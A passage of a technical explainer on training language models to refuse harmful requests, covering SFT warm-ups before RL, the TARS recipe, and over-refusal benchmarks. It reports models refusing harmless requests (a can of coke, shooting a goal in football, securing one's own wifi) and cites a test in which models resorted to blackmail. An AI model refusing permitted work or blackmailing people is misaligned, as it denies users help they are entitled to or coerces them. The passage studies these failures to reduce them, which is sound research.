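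Anthropic reported in May 2026 that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than training on demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. This at first seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' result. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives figures from a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail. Training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses lowered it to 3%. Blackmail is a different problem from answering a harmful request, so the size of the effect may not carry over to refusals.

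The two findings are compatible if models benefit from seeing why a decision is right. A worked case or a principle with its reasons can show this, whereas a long list of prohibitions may only teach the model to match requests against the list. Developers can also teach the policy separately from the demonstrations. In "model spec midtraining", Anthropic trained models to understand the document describing their intended behaviour, and found that this improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

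### When flawed demonstrations are good enough

Demonstrations for a warm-up don't have to be perfect, because RL later scores the model's own answers. If the model refuses half of the harmful requests after the warm-up and answers the rest, RL can give the refusals a higher reward and strengthen them. Gandhi and colleagues' models learned to solve puzzles after training on solutions that were all wrong, because the solutions still showed useful ways of working.

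Jin and colleagues found two kinds of flaw in their case-based demonstrations. Some refused without reasoning, and others reasoned badly and then complied. They designed an RL reward that penalises both, giving −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for refusing without reasoning and 1 for refusing with it. Models trained with this reward resisted attacks better than models fine-tuned on the demonstrations, and answered more harmless prompts. But the RL started from the original models instead of the fine-tuned ones, so it didn't have to correct anything learned from the flawed demonstrations.

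RL is unlikely to correct a flaw that doesn't lower the reward. Suppose that after the warm-up a model complies with 50% of harmful requests, refuses curtly 40% of the time and gives an explained refusal 10% of the time. If both kinds of refusal score 1, RL increases the ratio of curt refusals to explained ones. Curt refusals start out four times as common, so under the policy gradient formula their logit at first rises four times as fast. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, curt refusals outnumber explained ones by about 30 to 1 by the time compliance has fallen to 1%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer".

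A KL penalty would limit the effect but wouldn't reverse it. Under the penalty, the optimal policy keeps the original ratio between two answers with equal rewards, which here is 4 to 1. With or without the penalty, the warm-up data determines which kind of refusal the finished model gives more often.

A reward that penalizes a flaw in the demonstrations can still fail to correct it if the model never samples anything better. For example, if every demonstration is curt, a thorough warm-up may leave no explained refusals in the rollouts, so RL has nothing to compare the curt ones with. The warm-up was supposed to solve this same problem for missing refusals, but here the explanations are missing. Keeping some variety in the demonstrations makes this less likely.

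Errors can go unnoticed when the same judge model filters the demonstrations and scores answers during reinforcement learning, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment. If the judge misreads part of the safety policy, it accepts bad demonstrations and later rewards the same mistake. Checking a sample by hand, or with a different model, would catch some of these errors.

Flaws in the reasoning can also survive RL when it scores only the final answer, as in safe completions. A demonstration might misquote the policy and still reach a sensible refusal. A model that repeats the misquotation in its reasoning would still earn full reward for that refusal. It may then apply the false rule to another request and get the wrong result.

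RL may also never reveal the error. If the demonstrations include a refusal to list insults, but the RL prompts contain only clearly harmful requests, no rollout will show that the model has become too cautious. The RL prompts need to include the kinds of harmless requests that the demonstrations might have taught the model to refuse. Even then, RL may not fix everything, because *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* suggests that in some models the habits taught by demonstrations last through RL.

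## How much warm-up to give and how to run RL after it

If the warm-up is too short, the model still almost never refuses, so most groups of rollouts earn equal rewards. If it is too long, the model answers each request in nearly the same way every time, and the rewards within a group are again nearly equal. The best length is in between. Developers often look for it by keeping the checkpoint that scores best after SFT, but that checkpoint can be a poor starting point for RL.

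### How often the warmed-up model should refuse

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate the success rate below which more than half of all groups have equal rewards and so give the model nothing to learn from. Under the same formula for mixed groups that Liao and colleagues use, that rate is about 16% for groups of four, 8.3% for groups of eight, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32.

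The formula is symmetric in successes and failures, so most groups of eight are also uniform when the success rate is above 91.7%. In the two-option model, SFT raises the refusal rate from 0.1% past the lower threshold after about 2.3 units of training and past the upper one after about 10. In this simple model, the developer therefore has a wide range of points at which to stop SFT.

Once a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, problems are more likely to show up on harmless ones. If a long warm-up has taught the model to decline questions about securing one's own wifi, all eight rollouts for such a question may be refusals with the same low score. RL then has no helpful answer to strengthen, which is the reverse of the problem the warm-up was meant to solve. The developer therefore has to check harmless prompts as well as harmful ones before deciding that a warm-up is the right length.

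### Why the best-scoring version can be a poor start

During SFT, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and normally keep the one with the highest test score. In *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026) found that, for mathematical reasoning, this checkpoint often isn't the best start for RL. According to Machine Heart's summary, *SFT Scores Don't Predict RL Potential*, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on AIME and AMC competition problems and the MATH-500 benchmark.

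Li and colleagues blame what they call distributional forgetting. The model moves too far from the range of answers that the base model would have given, and it does so before the usual signs of overfitting appear. In their experiments, the checkpoints with the most diverse answers consistently gave the best results after RL. They recommend two measures of diversity as signals for when to stop:

- *Entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is −Σ p ln p, summed over the tokens, in units called nats. A model that is torn equally between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives 99% to the first and 1% to the second has an entropy of 0.06.
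- *Self-BLEU* measures how many short word sequences a model's answers to the same prompt have in common. A high value means that the answers are nearly copies of each other.

Aphale and Liu trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions and saved checkpoints after between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The last column of the table shows the highest pass@10 reached during RL, where pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten answers is correct. The figures are averages over three repetitions.

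| Passes through the SFT data | Entropy before RL | Single answers correct before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The checkpoint that answered best before RL did worst during it, in all three repetitions. The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the last column records peaks, estimated from 20 answers to each of 40 problems. When Aphale and Liu sampled 128 answers per problem after RL, pass@10 was 64.3% for the model with 1.9 warm-up passes, 59.7% for the one with a single pass and 55.3% for the one with 5.8. By this measure the shortest warm-up wasn't the best. All five models had a lower pass@10 after RL than before it.

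A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, didn't show the problem. Before RL, it got between 35% and 41% of single answers right, far above the 8.3% threshold. RL improved it slightly from all four checkpoints tested, and the longest warm-up did about as well as the others. A long warm-up therefore seems most dangerous when the model's success rate is only a little above the threshold. A short warm-up for refusals would leave a model that started near zero in that same range.

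Other experiments also suggest that the strongest checkpoint before RL is not always the best one to start from. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models that started RL from stronger checkpoints sometimes finished well behind models that started from weaker ones. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started RL on a 30-billion-parameter model from checkpoints taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the SFT data. Training eventually collapsed from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints, although the 16-pass checkpoint had a higher success rate before RL than the 8-pass one.

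It is less clear why long SFT does harm. Aphale and Liu describe a cycle in which a model with low entropy writes nearly identical answers, the answers in each group get equal rewards, the gradient vanishes and the model gets worse. In one run from the longest warm-up, the share of correct answers fell to 2% by step 200, and at that rate about 85% of groups have equal rewards. But the model began at 18.7%, where only about 19% of groups would have equal rewards if the problems were equally hard. Equal rewards can therefore explain why the model didn't recover, but not why its success rate fell.

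In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed almost the opposite symptom. They trained a model with about four billion parameters on mathematics for 2 or 32 passes. The longer training raised the share of correct answers only from 15.2% to 15.8% but cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. During RL, the overtrained model had larger gradients, yet its parameters moved less and its results improved less. Liu and colleagues think that long SFT pushes a few parameters very far from their original values, to a region where the objective changes so sharply that successive updates achieve little. If so, counting groups with equal rewards would miss part of the damage.

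Low diversity doesn't always make RL fail either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) ran GRPO for 40 steps from models whose entropy had collapsed during earlier RL that rewarded properties of the model's own probabilities instead of correct code. One collapsed model reached 14.8% accuracy, compared with 15.1% for a more diverse checkpoint of the same run, but the most severely collapsed model didn't recover. These models had lost their diversity through RL, so they may not behave like models that lost it through SFT.

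### Choosing where to stop

The right number of passes depends on the amount of data, the learning rate and the model, so a fixed number won't transfer between projects. Aphale and Liu recommend about two passes for their coding models, whereas the 30-billion-parameter model collapsed after one pass and did better with eight. A short warm-up can be enough when the demonstrations mainly teach a way of responding, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment with demonstrations for 1% of the prompts. Some models may need no warm-up. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found in *RL Excursions during Pre-training* that running RL directly on base models partway through pre-training often matched SFT followed by RL.

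Entropy takes little compute to measure, and it seems to reflect the variation between rollouts that GRPO needs. *Search-E1* (2026) sampled five rollouts per question from a series of checkpoints and found that three measures of how much the rollouts differed closely followed entropy. But entropy alone isn't enough to decide when to stop the warm-up. SFT often lowers it from the start, so picking the checkpoint with the highest entropy could mean picking one with hardly any warm-up.

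Liu and colleagues' measurements illustrate this. The gap in the last column is the chance that at least one of several answers is correct minus the chance that a single answer is correct.

| Checkpoint | Entropy | Single answers correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| Moderately trained | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| Overtrained | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

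Entropy is highest in the undertrained model, but the gap is largest in the moderately trained one. The gap is more relevant to the developer because it counts only variety that includes good answers. Entropy can also be high because a model sometimes writes nonsense, and RL can't make much use of that variety.

The same weakness appears in Aphale and Liu's work. The correlation with the peak result was 0.69 for entropy before RL and −0.75 for the share of correct answers. High entropy was therefore no better a predictor than a low share of correct answers, and both may reflect how long SFT had lasted. The checkpoint with 3.8 passes had higher entropy than the two before it but still did worse.

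They also tried to restore entropy with label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to every token in its vocabulary. The model then answered 60% of problems correctly before RL, the highest score in the study, but its peak pass@10 during RL was 21.4%, the lowest. Label smoothing raises entropy by spreading probability over arbitrary tokens, which doesn't give RL useful alternatives to compare.

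For refusals, a developer could save about five checkpoints during the warm-up and sample eight answers from each to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with the temperature and reward that RL will use. That is 8,000 answers, about a sixth of a run with 48,000 rollouts. For each checkpoint and each category, the developer would record:

1. the share of groups whose rewards differ noticeably
2. the average reward and the best reward in each group
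3. entropy and self-BLEU over whole answers

A sensible first choice is the earliest checkpoint at which most groups are mixed in every harmful category and the best answers to harmless prompts are still good. This rule is an inference from the work on mathematics and code, and applying it to refusals takes judgement because they naturally resemble each other. If nearly all of a model's refusals begin with the same four words, entropy at the start of the answer will be low even when the explanations that follow vary. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token and set their warning level at 0.18 nats. They calibrated that figure on one coding model, so it shouldn't serve as a standard for others.

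Another approach is to change SFT to preserve more variety. Li and colleagues developed a loss that gives less weight to a token once the model is already confident about it, and relaxes the training on later tokens when the text so far fits the demonstrations well. On their mathematics benchmarks, RL after this warm-up beat RL after ordinary SFT. *SED-SFT* (2026) rewards entropy only at selected tokens, and improved results after RL by an average of 2.06 points on one model and 1.20 on another. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 5.0 points with a related method. For a warm-up on a few hundred or a few thousand refusals, stopping earlier is simpler and may have much of the same effect.

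A developer can try to repair a model that is already overtrained. Liu and colleagues average each parameter with its value in the base model, then reset the neurons that contribute most to overconfident predictions. An equal mixture kept much of what SFT had taught and restored most of the lost entropy, and the full method recovered the gains from RL. Moving the parameters back towards a model that complies could also remove some refusals, so the developer would have to measure the refusal rate again.

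### TARS, a complete recipe

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a warm-up and RL run for safety in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Its method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), trains a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to reason about a request before answering it.

For the warm-up, they collected 1,000 harmful prompts from three public datasets and had DeepSeek-R1 write four answers to each, including its reasoning. Removing answers with empty reasoning left about 3,600 demonstrations. They didn't require every demonstration to be safe, because the warm-up was mainly meant to show the model how to reason about a request. They trained for three passes, about 675 steps, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 16 demonstrations per step.

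RL used 2,000 new prompts. The harmful ones came from two of the same datasets and from an automated search for requests that the warmed-up model handled badly. The search covered ten kinds of risk, such as fraud and self-harm, in twelve styles, such as slang, role play and misspelling. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and the other half were ambiguous requests that sound harmful but aren't, such as one for a tutorial on running a parody account that nobody would mistake for the real person.

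Kim and colleagues trained five versions in which harmful prompts made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the total. They used GRPO with groups of eight, three passes through the prompts, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Each run scored 48,000 rollouts and took five to ten hours on four GPUs. At this scale, it is practical for a developer to run RL from several checkpoints and compare the results directly.

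#### The reward

The reward for a rollout is a product of two parts:

reward = f × s, for a harmful prompt

reward = f × h, for a harmless prompt

The format score f is 1 if the answer contains the markers that open and close the reasoning, in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The safety score s comes from a moderation tool that rates the final answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. If the highest rating, m, is below 0.1, s is 1, and otherwise it is 1 − m. For helpfulness, a general preference model gives an unbounded number u, and the score h is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which lies between 0 and 1.

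The table applies the formula to some invented ratings.

| Prompt | Answer | Ratings | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a neighbour's wifi | Refusal, correct format | f = 1, m = 0.02 | 1 |
| Break into a neighbour's wifi | Instructions, correct format | f = 1, m = 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Break into a neighbour's wifi | Refusal, closing marker missing | f = 0, m = 0.02 | 0 |
| Secure one's own wifi | Useful answer, correct format | f = 1, u = 2 | 0.88 |
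| Secure one's own wifi | Refusal, correct format | f = 1, u = −2 | 0.12 |

Suppose a group for the first request contains six sets of instructions, one correct refusal and one refusal missing the closing marker. The average reward is about 0.24 and the standard deviation about 0.29. GRPO gives the correct refusal an advantage of +2.61, each set of instructions −0.30 and the badly formatted refusal −0.81. The update therefore penalizes the badly formatted refusal almost three times as much as each set of instructions. If the model refused often but rarely got the format right, RL could at first make it refuse less.

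The format score is also a strong reason for the warm-up in this recipe. The original Qwen model hadn't learned to put its reasoning between markers, so without the SFT stage nearly every rollout would probably have scored 0, whether it refused or not. The argument that RL can't reward what the model never samples applies here more to the format than to refusal.

Because the safety score checks only for harmful content, a blank answer or a change of subject also earns the full reward of 1.

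#### A light or a heavy warm-up

Kim and colleagues first tried a heavier warm-up, with six passes over the demonstrations at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Measured crudely as learning rate times number of steps, this was nearly seven times as much training as the light warm-up. The heavily trained model reasoned confidently about safety. After RL, however, the five versions trained on different mixtures of prompts covered a narrower range of results and offered worse combinations of safety and helpfulness than the versions that began with the light warm-up.

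They also tried a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which left the model undertrained. After RL, this model did slightly worse than the heavy version. The heavy version had clearly overfitted, since its error on held-out demonstrations rose during training. On this task, too little SFT therefore did at least as much harm as too much.

To find out why the light warm-up worked best, they sampled eight answers to the harmless RL prompts from each checkpoint and scored them with the reward.

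| Learning rate in the warm-up | Average score | Average of the best of eight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.054 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.038 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.849 | 0.912 | 0.064 |

Kim and colleagues argue that the light version's high best-of-eight score shows it was more diverse and so explored better. The last column, calculated from their figures, doesn't support that reading. The light version had the smallest difference between its best and average scores, and the heavy version had the largest. This doesn't prove that the light version was less diverse, because scores can't exceed 1, which limits the difference for a model with a high average. A simpler explanation fits the figures just as well. The demonstrations covered only harmful prompts, so heavy training on them may have made the model worse at answering ordinary ones. The result is good evidence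 for a light warm-up, but only weak evidence that diversity is the reason it works.

#### The mixture of prompts

In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts in RL. The reward quickly rose to its maximum and the answers became much shorter. The trained model also refused harmless questions. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned briefly that instructions might lead to injuries, and offered to talk about the rules instead.

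This happens because refusing a harmful prompt earns a reward of 1 however little the model reasons first. A model trained only on harmful prompts therefore gets no extra reward for working out whether a request is harmful, and the easiest way to score well is to refuse everything. Once it does, all responses in each group earn the same reward, so training stops correcting it. The developer may not notice the problem, because a reward of 1 in every group looks like success on a chart.

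During RL, the model settled on the shortest kind of reasoning it had seen in the warm-up demonstrations. When some demonstrations had empty reasoning, the model left out its reasoning altogether after RL and replied with a one-line refusal. A handful of bad demonstrations can therefore have a large effect if they show the model a shortcut that the reward doesn't penalise.

Adding harmless prompts, scored for helpfulness, largely solved the problem. The model lost reward if it refused them, so it had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and its reasoning grew longer as the share of harmless prompts rose. Adding ambiguous prompts to the versions with 50%, 70% and 90% harmful prompts further reduced needless refusals without making the model less safe. Raising the share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse more.

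Kim and colleagues also tried having the preference model score responses to the harmful prompts too. This gave similar combinations of safety and helpfulness, but over a narrower range. With separate scores, the developer can choose a safer but somewhat less helpful model when needed.

#### What each stage contributed

To test what RL added, Kim and colleagues gave the warmed-up model a second round of SFT instead of RL, using the same prompts and eight DeepSeek-R1 answers to each. They measured how often each model withstood automated attacks on HarmBench requests. Against PAIR, which rewrites the request, the RL model had a defence rate of 94% and the SFT model 73%. Against GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, the rates were 93% and 83%. These results are for models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and exclude answers in which the reasoning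 did not end properly.

In this recipe, most of the safety came from RL. More SFT didn't close the gap, and neither did selecting the eight highest-reward demonstrations out of 16. Changing the share of harmful prompts also had little effect on the SFT models. A model trained by RL without reasoning did better overall than the SFT models that reasoned, though not against GCG attacks.

The warm-up itself made the model only slightly safer, and the model refused much less often afterward, even though every prompt in the demonstrations was harmful. The drop in refusals is less surprising given that DeepSeek-R1 often gave careful advice instead of refusing. For example, one demonstration responds to a question about beating up someone larger by giving advice on dealing with the conflict. The warm-up taught the model to use the format, reason about requests and be somewhat more helpful, but not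 to refuse where it previously hadn't.

Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct was already instruction-tuned and could decline requests before the warm-up. Kim and colleagues leave models without safety training to future work. They also didn't run RL without a warm-up, since even the model trained without reasoning began with SFT on plain answers. TARS is therefore a useful guide to warm-up length and prompt mixture, but it can't show whether a model that never refuses could learn to refuse through RL alone.

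### Signs to watch during the run

Even careful measurements before RL can't guarantee a good run, so the developer has to keep measuring during it. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared two warm-ups for agents, which are models that act in an environment over several steps. One warm-up trained the model only on actions, and the other also trained it to predict how the environment would respond. At four billion parameters, the two models began RL with similar rewards and similar entropy. Under identical GRPO training, the first model's entropy fell and only partly recovered, while the second model's entropy kept rising late in the run. The second model's reward also finished higher.

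The **share of groups with mixed rewards** shows most directly whether RL has anything to learn from. A developer should record it separately for harmful and harmless prompts, together with the average reward, because a falling share can mean either success or failure. The share falls when all eight answers to each weapons request are good refusals, which means the model has learned that category and harder prompts can replace the easy ones. It also falls when all eight answers to each harmless question are refusals, in which case the run is failing and more of the same training won't fix it.

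Aphale and Liu reduced the problem in advance by filtering the prompts. They sampled 16 answers to each candidate prompt from a checkpoint in the middle of their range and kept the prompts with 1 to 14 correct answers. A similar filter would suit harmful prompts. Developers should be more careful with harmless prompts, because the filter would remove questions that the model always refuses, and those questions show over-refusal. It is better to warm the model up on a few helpful answers to such questions than to drop them.

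**Answer length** was the clearest warning sign in Kim and colleagues' runs on harmful prompts, where it dropped sharply as the reward reached its maximum. Shorter answers aren't always a bad sign, though. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, the version that finished with the higher reward also wrote shorter rollouts. When length changes quickly, someone should read sample answers from before and after the change to see whether the model has become more concise or has stopped reasoning.

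For **diversity**, Aphale and Liu suggest comparing entropy at steps 10 and 150 and stopping the run if it has fallen by more than half. On a 400-step run, stopping then saves more than 60% of the computing time. The rule is rough and can miss bad runs. In their results, it catches the run with the longest warm-up, where entropy fell by 64%, but it misses the run with 3.8 passes of warm-up, where entropy fell by only 28% and the final result was the second-worst. A sharp fall is still a reason to look at the rollouts.

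Changing the RL settings may not fix a run whose diversity has collapsed. When Aphale and Liu added a KL penalty with β = 0.01, peak pass@10 fell from 52.7% to 46.1% for the longest warm-up and from 82.4% to 68.4% for the shortest. They tried only one strength, in single runs, so another value might do better. But a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so it does little to help if the warm-up has already reduced diversity. Going back to an earlier SFT checkpoint is more promising.

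**Refusals on harmless prompts** need their own test set, kept out of training and run every 50 steps or so. The training reward can stay high despite these refusals, particularly when most of the prompts are harmful. If 90% are harmful, a model that refuses everything would still earn an average reward of about 0.91 with the invented ratings above. The test set also has to be large enough to distinguish a real rise in refusals from chance. With 200 prompts and one answer to each, a rise from 5% to 10% is only ten more refusals, which could almost be chance. If the rise continues at the next test, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint and resume with a larger share of harmless and ambiguous prompts.

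## Over-refusal: causes, measurement and correction

Most of a model's refusals can be wrong even if its false-refusal rate looks small in a test, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A model that refuses 2% of harmless requests makes about 20 wrong refusals for each harmful request. Even if it refuses 95% of the harmful ones, fewer than 1 in 20 of its refusals are justified. Cutting the false-refusal rate to 0.2% would leave about two wrong refusals per harmful request.

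The best-known early case is the Llama 2 chat models, which Meta released in July 2023. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested the largest one on 250 harmless questions. With its original system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation, the model refused 38% outright and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it said it couldn't explain how to obtain illegal drugs. Meta later dropped the system prompt, partly in response to an early version of these results. Without it, the model still refused 14% outright, so the prompt caused only some of the refusals.

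### How supervised training spreads refusals

Röttger and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 learned to react to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole request. If "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in its safety data, SFT could have taught the model to associate the word with refusal. Meta hasn't published the data, so the researchers couldn't check. Later experiments with known training data support the idea.

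According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, when SFT makes a model more likely to refuse request x, it also changes the probability of refusing another request x′, by an amount roughly proportional to their similarity K(x′, x). This similarity depends on whether training on the two requests would push the model's parameters in the same directions. It is high between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound like them, such as asking how to "terminate" people one dislikes and asking how to eliminate jobs at a company. SFT hardly changed the similarity, so refusals of both kinds of request rose together. Partway through training, the model had about a 10% chance of refusing even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form. The carry-over between prompts that helps RL learn rare refusals therefore also causes over-refusal.

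If this explanation is right, making the two kinds of request less similar inside the model should reduce over-refusal. The researchers tested this by adding a training stage before SFT that pushed apart the model's internal representations of 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of the harmless prompts in the OR-Bench benchmark, compared with 34% after SFT alone, and its safety score fell by only one point. Adding the lookalikes to the SFT data instead raised the share of harmless prompts answered to 53%. However, a judge model preferred the answers of the model trained with the extra stage to those of the ordinary SFT model in only about 46% of comparisons.

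The form of the demonstrations matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* tested whether models learn to associate stock refusals with particular words. It trained a separate model for each of five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot), adding a stock refusal only to answers whose request contained the chosen word, about 51 of the 256 safety examples. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, compared with 88% when no answers had stock refusals. For "steal", the figure fell from 64% to 52%. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but this result is less clear because the figure also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the other four. With only 50 test prompts per word, some of the smaller differences could be chance.

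An opening phrase can cause over-refusal even if it isn't a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless prompts when every explanation in its safety examples began with "Thank you for asking!", compared with 71% without the greeting. The model probably learns to produce the fixed opening after alarming words, then continues with the kind of text that followed it in training. When the opening was a refusal, using 15 different phrases instead of one raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 55%, so variety reduces over-refusal but doesn't eliminate it.

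### How RL can reward refusing everything

If every RL prompt is harmful, a model can earn full reward by refusing everything, as Kim and colleagues found in their early runs. Adding harmless prompts corrects this only if the model might confuse them with harmful ones.

Consider a set of prompts that the model can't tell apart, of which a share q are harmful. In the earlier example with invented ratings, a refusal earned 1 on a harmful prompt and 0.12 on a harmless one, while an answer earned 0.15 and 0.88. Refusing the whole set earns more on average when

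q + 0.12(1 − q) > 0.15q + 0.88(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 47%. What matters is the share of harmful prompts among the ones that look alike, not among all the training prompts. Suppose half the prompts are harmful questions about weapons and the other half are requests for poems and help with algebra. Nearly every prompt that mentions a weapon is then harmful, so the model can refuse all of them and still earn almost the full reward.

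Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported this pattern in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They used PPO to train an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which had been fine-tuned to stop refusing. The reward depended on whether a response was harmful, and the harmless data came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. After training, the model refused none of the school mathematics problems in a test set, but it refused 98% of the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench, up from 17%.

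### How the benchmarks are built

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand, with 25 harmless questions of each of ten types. Some questions use an alarming word in a harmless sense, such as killing a Python process. Others are about historical events, violence in video games or the definitions of crimes. The researchers also wrote 200 harmful questions that differ as little as possible from the harmless ones, such as a question about killing a person. They read every answer themselves and classified it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Searching for stock phrases was less reliable. It counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with "I'm sorry to hear".

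XSTest contains only short English questions with no earlier conversation, so a good score doesn't show that a model handles other harmless requests well, though a poor score does reveal a real weakness. The test has also become too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama 3 70B already answered nearly all of it properly. And because the questions are public, developers can train on them, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* did with all 250.

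Cui and colleagues automated the writing of harder prompts to produce them in large numbers. An open model, Mixtral 8x7B, generated 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrote each one as five requests meant to be safe but sound harmful. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. The researchers also selected a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and included 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything.

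Some of the "harmless" prompts may be harmful. In a comparison with expert labels, the three-model panel passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed would be too. At that rate, about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts would be harmful, which is more than the whole hard subset. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so selecting prompts that models refused would concentrate these errors in the hard subset unless further checks removed them. The selection also exaggerates refusal rates. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset but 73% of the full set.

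Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, aimed for more variety and added a human check. One model extracts people, places, objects and ideas from harmful prompts, and a second writes a harmless request around them. A third generates arguments about whether the request is really unsafe, and the second model revises the request in response. The method keeps a request only if at least one of several models refuses it and a final judge classifies it as harmless. For the 1,100-prompt test set, people selected requests that sound sensitive but that a model can answer safely with enough context. The prompts cover 44 categories, and another 15,000 come with answers for training.

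*FalseReject* also measures a "useful safety rate", which counts a safe partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. This is fairer than treating every answer as either a refusal or full compliance, but a model that gave a cautious partial answer to everything would score 100% on both kinds of prompt without ever fully answering a harmless question. The ordinary compliance rate, which Zhang and colleagues also report, would reveal this problem. In their tests of 29 models, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the prompts and DeepSeek-R1 with about 88%. Larger models weren't consistently better.

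Over-refusal remains common in newer tests. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave identical biology prompts to a range of models and found refusal rates from under 1% for Llama 3.3 70B to about 95% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers had written as legitimate research requests. The overall refusal rate was 30%, or 47% if partial answers and failures to respond counted as refusals.

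### Reporting safety and compliance together

A model may have a low refusal rate on harmless prompts only because it rarely refuses anything. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, one Mistral model refused 0.8% of the harmless questions outright, but it also refused only 23.5% of the harmful ones. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cut refusals on the hard harmless prompts from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

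A single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error a model makes. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether models let an AI agent's action proceed or hold it back. A rule that lets every action proceed is right in 52.8% of cases, but it misses every action that should be stopped. The models in the study erred in the other direction, holding back 28.1% of the actions that should have proceeded and letting through only 1.0% of those that should have been stopped.

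Refusing a harmless prompt and answering a harmful one needn't count as equally serious errors. Röttger and colleagues accept some over-refusal if it makes a model much safer, and the right balance depends on how the developer will use the model. To choose that balance, the developer needs both error rates, measured on the same version of the model with the same system prompt. Results on harmless prompts should also separate full answers, partial answers and refusals.

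None of these benchmarks can measure a rate like the 2% in the opening example, because their prompts are deliberately borderline and ordinary requests rarely provoke refusals. Developers therefore also need a large random sample of real requests. If a model refuses none of 1,500 harmless requests, the rule for zero refusals given earlier puts its false-refusal rate below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence.

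### Matching harmless prompts to harmful ones

In a March 2026 study, Xue and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal by changing the harmless part of the training data. They call the harmless wording in a harmful request a "refusal trigger". For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents also mentions an office, a cabinet and retrieving documents. SFT on refusals can teach the model to associate these harmless details with refusal, as well as the theft.

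GPT-4o removed the harmful part of each training request and kept the rest. For example, a request about a filing cabinet became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely. Only rewritten requests that GPT-4o would answer were kept. After SFT on refusals alone, the uncensored Llama 3 model refused all of these harmless requests, up from 4% before training.

The researchers then used 248 matched harmless examples in place of about 22,000 from Alpaca. The table shows results for the uncensored Llama 3 model. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests.

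| Training | School maths problems refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | HEx-PHI requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17% | 85% |
| SFT with Alpaca | 96% | 100% | 0% |
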